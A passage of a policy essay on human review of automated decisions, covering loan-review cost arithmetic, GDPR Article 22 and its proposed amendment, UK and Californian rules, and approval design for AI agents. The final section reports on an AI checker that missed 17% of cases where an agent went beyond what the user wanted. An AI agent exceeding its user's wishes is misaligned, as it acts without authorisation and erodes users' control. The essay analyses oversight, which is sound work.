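The calculation uses a single cost for an error, regardless of who bears it. A wrongful refusal might cost the lender £400 in lost profit and the applicant £4,000. A lender that counted only its own loss would skip the review. If both losses are counted, the review gains £22.44, which clearly justifies its £3 cost. This is a good reason for regulators not to leave the choice of which decisions to review entirely to lenders.

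Software can also work badly for one group of applicants even when its average error rate is low. If it errs in 1% of cases for 900 applicants and 11% for the other 100, the overall rate is still 2%. Reviewing a decision about one of those 100 gains about £20, even when an error costs only £400. Unless somebody reviews at least a random sample of decisions, the lender won't know that the overall rate is 2% or notice when it rises.

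More elaborate cost models have the same limits. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) models a firm that gives each task to the person or AI agent with the lowest risk-adjusted cost. The AI's cost includes a fixed development cost spread over every use, so £100,000 of development adds £10 per decision over 10,000 decisions and 10p over a million. The risks include unreliable output, breaches of regulation and damage to the firm's reputation. All the work on a task goes to the candidate with the lowest risk-adjusted cost unless there is a tie or the firm must keep a minimum share for people.

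Banerjee and colleagues state that their model does not explain how firms allocate formal decision rights and accountability. Their minimum human share suggests that a duty to provide human judgement should be added to the model as a constraint the firm must satisfy, rather than as a cost that a cheap enough system could outweigh.

### The exceptions in European law

In the SCHUFA case, the EU Court treated Article 22 of the GDPR as a prohibition on significant decisions made solely by automated means. The article's second paragraph allows an organisation to make such a decision if the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents.

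The lender would struggle to justify its 600 unread refusals on the basis of consent. Consent must be freely given, and an applicant who can't get a loan without agreeing to automated refusal has little choice. Unless a statute authorises the refusals, the lender has to argue that they are necessary for a contract.

European data protection authorities do not take "necessary" to mean that no person could do the job. Their guidance accepts that an employer with tens of thousands of applications for a post may need software to make the initial selection. On the stricter reading, automating 600 loan decisions looks convenient rather than necessary, because a loan officer could read the files in 50 hours at five minutes each. That reading would leave the exception covering almost nothing, since people decided loans without software for centuries.

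Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. An applicant lawfully refused by an automated system can therefore have a person intervene, but only after the refusal and only on request. Stricter conditions apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

### The EU proposal to amend Article 22

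On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law summarised in the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. The new Article 22 would allow a significant decision to rest solely on automated processing only where one of the same three conditions holds. It would add that a decision can be necessary for a contract "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means".

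The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) includes the Commission's reasoning that an organisation should be free to automate a decision even if a human could also take it. If several automated methods work equally well, the organisation should use the least intrusive. It would therefore compare an automated method with other automated methods, and no longer with a human decision-maker.

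European Digital Rights, a network of civil liberties groups, objects to both changes. Its *Beyond Simplification* argues that the article would turn from a prohibition with exceptions into a permission with conditions, and that automated decisions could become the default in employment, credit and access to services. The objection to the change to the necessity test is the stronger of the two, because removing the comparison with a human would change which cases are allowed. Replacing "prohibited unless" with "allowed only where" would cover the same cases if the list that follows stayed the same, although courts tend to read exceptions to a prohibition narrowly.

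A study for the European Trade Union Institute applied the proposal to past disputes. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) describes one in which four Uber drivers challenged the deactivation of their accounts after software flagged suspected fraud. For three of them, the court found that Uber had not shown meaningful human intervention. Nobody had heard the drivers' side, and Uber had not shown that its reviewers had enough information or authority to change the result.

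The study argues that the amendment would have strengthened Uber's position, because Uber could have called automated fraud detection necessary for its contracts even if a human could have made the decision. That is right about necessity, but Uber would still have had to let the drivers give their side and get a person to intervene, and the court's findings suggest that it would have had difficulty with those requirements too.

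The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, has changed the proposal more than once. In March, EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* (2026) welcomed the Council's first draft because it had dropped the change to Article 22. The May draft (Council of the EU, 2026) rewrote the article again, but restored the "right not to be subject" to such decisions. In *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, Barczentewicz (2026), who favours looser rules, notes that the sentence about human alternatives now appears only in recital 38, part of the explanatory text. Barczentewicz regrets this and considers the sentence the Commission's most useful clarification. A recital can guide a court's reading of "necessary", but it does not bind the court as an article would.

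None of this is law yet. The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The proposal has drawn more than 1,000 amendments in the European Parliament (Rijo, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, 2026). The Parliament has to adopt its own position before negotiations can start. Rudl (*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026) reports that this should happen in February. Until the two sides agree, lenders in the EU must follow the existing Article 22.

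### The British change

The UK has already gone further than the Commission proposes. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox (2026) describes the change as a shift from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive framework that relies on safeguards. The change took effect on 5 February 2026 and is not retroactive. Since then, a British lender has generally been able to refuse an applicant automatically without meeting one of the three exceptions, provided that it avoids sensitive data and has the safeguards in place.

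| Rules | Starting point | May software decide for a contract if a person could? | What the person can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR today | Prohibition with three exceptions | Doubtful when a person could easily do it | Human intervention, a say and a challenge |
| Commission proposal | Permission under three conditions | Yes | The same |
| Council draft, May 2026 | Prohibition with three exceptions | Yes, according to a recital | The same |
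| UK since 5 February 2026 | Permission, with limits for sensitive data | Yes, and a contract isn't required | The same, plus information about the decision |

The British approach relies heavily on applicants to complain. Given the appeal figures above, it would correct four wrongful refusals out of 20. Those who don't complain probably include the applicants who most need help, such as people who read English poorly or assume a computer must be right.

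The parallel rules for the police and other law enforcement bodies handle one version of this problem better. Under the *Data Protection Act 2018*, as amended, a police force can withhold the usual safeguards if, for example, telling a suspect about a decision would harm an investigation. The force must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement, so a suspect who cannot complain still gets a review. Lenders could likewise review decisions about applicants who are unlikely to appeal, without waiting for them to ask.

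These police rules also apply only to decisions with an adverse effect. They require safeguards when a system adds a suspect to an inquiry, but not when it drops one. The UK's general rules and the GDPR make no such distinction, although applicants seldom want a human to reconsider a loan approval. Ministers can also make regulations, with Parliament's approval, about what counts as meaningful human involvement, so this may change without a new Act.

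### Decisions reserved to people

Some rules reserve a decision for people however well a machine performs. The EU's AI Act does this for judges, though only in its explanatory text. Under Recital 61, AI tools can support judges, but "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". The binding part of the Act classifies systems that help judges research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to facts, as high-risk, but does not include automated judgments among the practices it bans. The recital alone would therefore not stop a government from using software to settle small parking disputes, though the government would have to take it into account and deal with the high-risk requirements and its own constitution.

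California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars a health insurer's software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed doctor or another qualified health professional may make that decision, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. Software may still approve care alone. This makes sense because a mistaken approval mostly costs the insurer money, while a mistaken denial can leave a patient untreated.

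Reserving the denial for a doctor would achieve little if the doctor could sign 50 denials in ten seconds, as former employees said happened at Cigna. California's requirement to consider the individual patient addresses this on paper, but to enforce it, a regulator would need to know how long doctors spend and which records they open. The law also does not stop software from refusing a claim on other grounds, such as a lapsed policy.

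The highest-stakes decision reserved for humans is whether to use nuclear weapons. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for human control over this decision when they met in Peru on 16 November 2024. Theirs was only a political statement, not a treaty, and it provides no means of checking what either country builds. Reserving the decision for humans is still easy to justify by the criteria above, because nobody can reverse a launch or appeal against one, and no record of successes could show that a machine was competent to order it.

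The statement covers only the decision to use the weapons, so AI could still do much of the preparation. In 1983 a Soviet warning system, which had no power to launch anything, reported five incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the alarm was false. A leader with ten minutes to respond to a mistaken AI assessment presented with high confidence would have full formal authority but little real control. To make human control more than a formality, the two countries would also have to agree on how their warning systems report uncertainty and how much time a leader gets to decide.

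### How AI agents ask for approval

Companies that build AI agents have to make this choice for small, frequent decisions. Asking the user before every step would make an agent barely useful, but an agent that never asks may buy the wrong thing. OpenAI trained Operator, a web-browsing agent it introduced in January 2025, to ask for approval before significant actions such as placing an order or sending an email. Operator could compare flights and fill in the booking form by itself, but the user had to approve the purchase. Under this arrangement, the user makes the commitment and can let the agent do as much of the preparation as they like.

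A user who is asleep or away cannot approve a purchase as an AI agent makes it. In September 2025, Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol, which covers purchases made with or without the user present. It uses "mandates", digital records that the user signs cryptographically so that others can detect any change. If the user is present, the agent finds the goods and the user signs a cart mandate, which lists the exact items and the price. If the user will be absent, they sign an intent mandate beforehand, which sets conditions such as a maximum price and a deadline. The agent can then, for example, buy concert tickets the moment they go on sale.

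A cart mandate records a commitment to a particular purchase. An intent mandate records advance authorisation, which has the weakness already seen in the credit director's agent. For example, a user might sign for "a warm winter coat, under £150, by Friday", and the agent might buy a non-refundable orange one for £149. The signature helps the shop and the bank in a dispute because it proves what the user authorised, but it does not show that the user would have chosen that coat. Adding "refundable" to the conditions would protect the user better than a longer description of the coat, because it would move the commitment point to the end of the return period.

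*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) suggests that many users stop approving individual steps as they gain experience. New users of Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software, let it act without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in. The figures are consistent with that, but the new and experienced users were different people, and those who stayed long enough to become experienced may have trusted the agent more from the start.

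Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission requests. As with loan officers, a high approval rate alone doesn't show that users are careless, since most of the requests may be harmless. But someone who has approved 50 harmless commands in an hour is unlikely to read the next one closely.

Anthropic responded with an "auto mode", in which another AI model checks actions and blocks the ones it judges dangerous. In the company's own test, the checker missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. A careful person would miss fewer, though the checker may well be better than a tired one. A buyer needs to know how many of the same cases users would have caught, but Anthropic did not measure this.

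People's attention is better used if agents ask for approval less often, and only for the actions that most need review. In Anthropic's study, only 0.8% of the actions that agents took through its developer platform appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. An agent that asked only about those would interrupt its user about eight times in 1,000 actions, which is few enough for the user to read each request properly. However, the estimate relies on an AI model's classification of the actions, and an agent that mistakes an irreversible action for a harmless one will take it without asking. Anyone who lets an agent work this way should therefore also withhold the passwords and permissions it would need for actions it must never take, such as deleting the live database.
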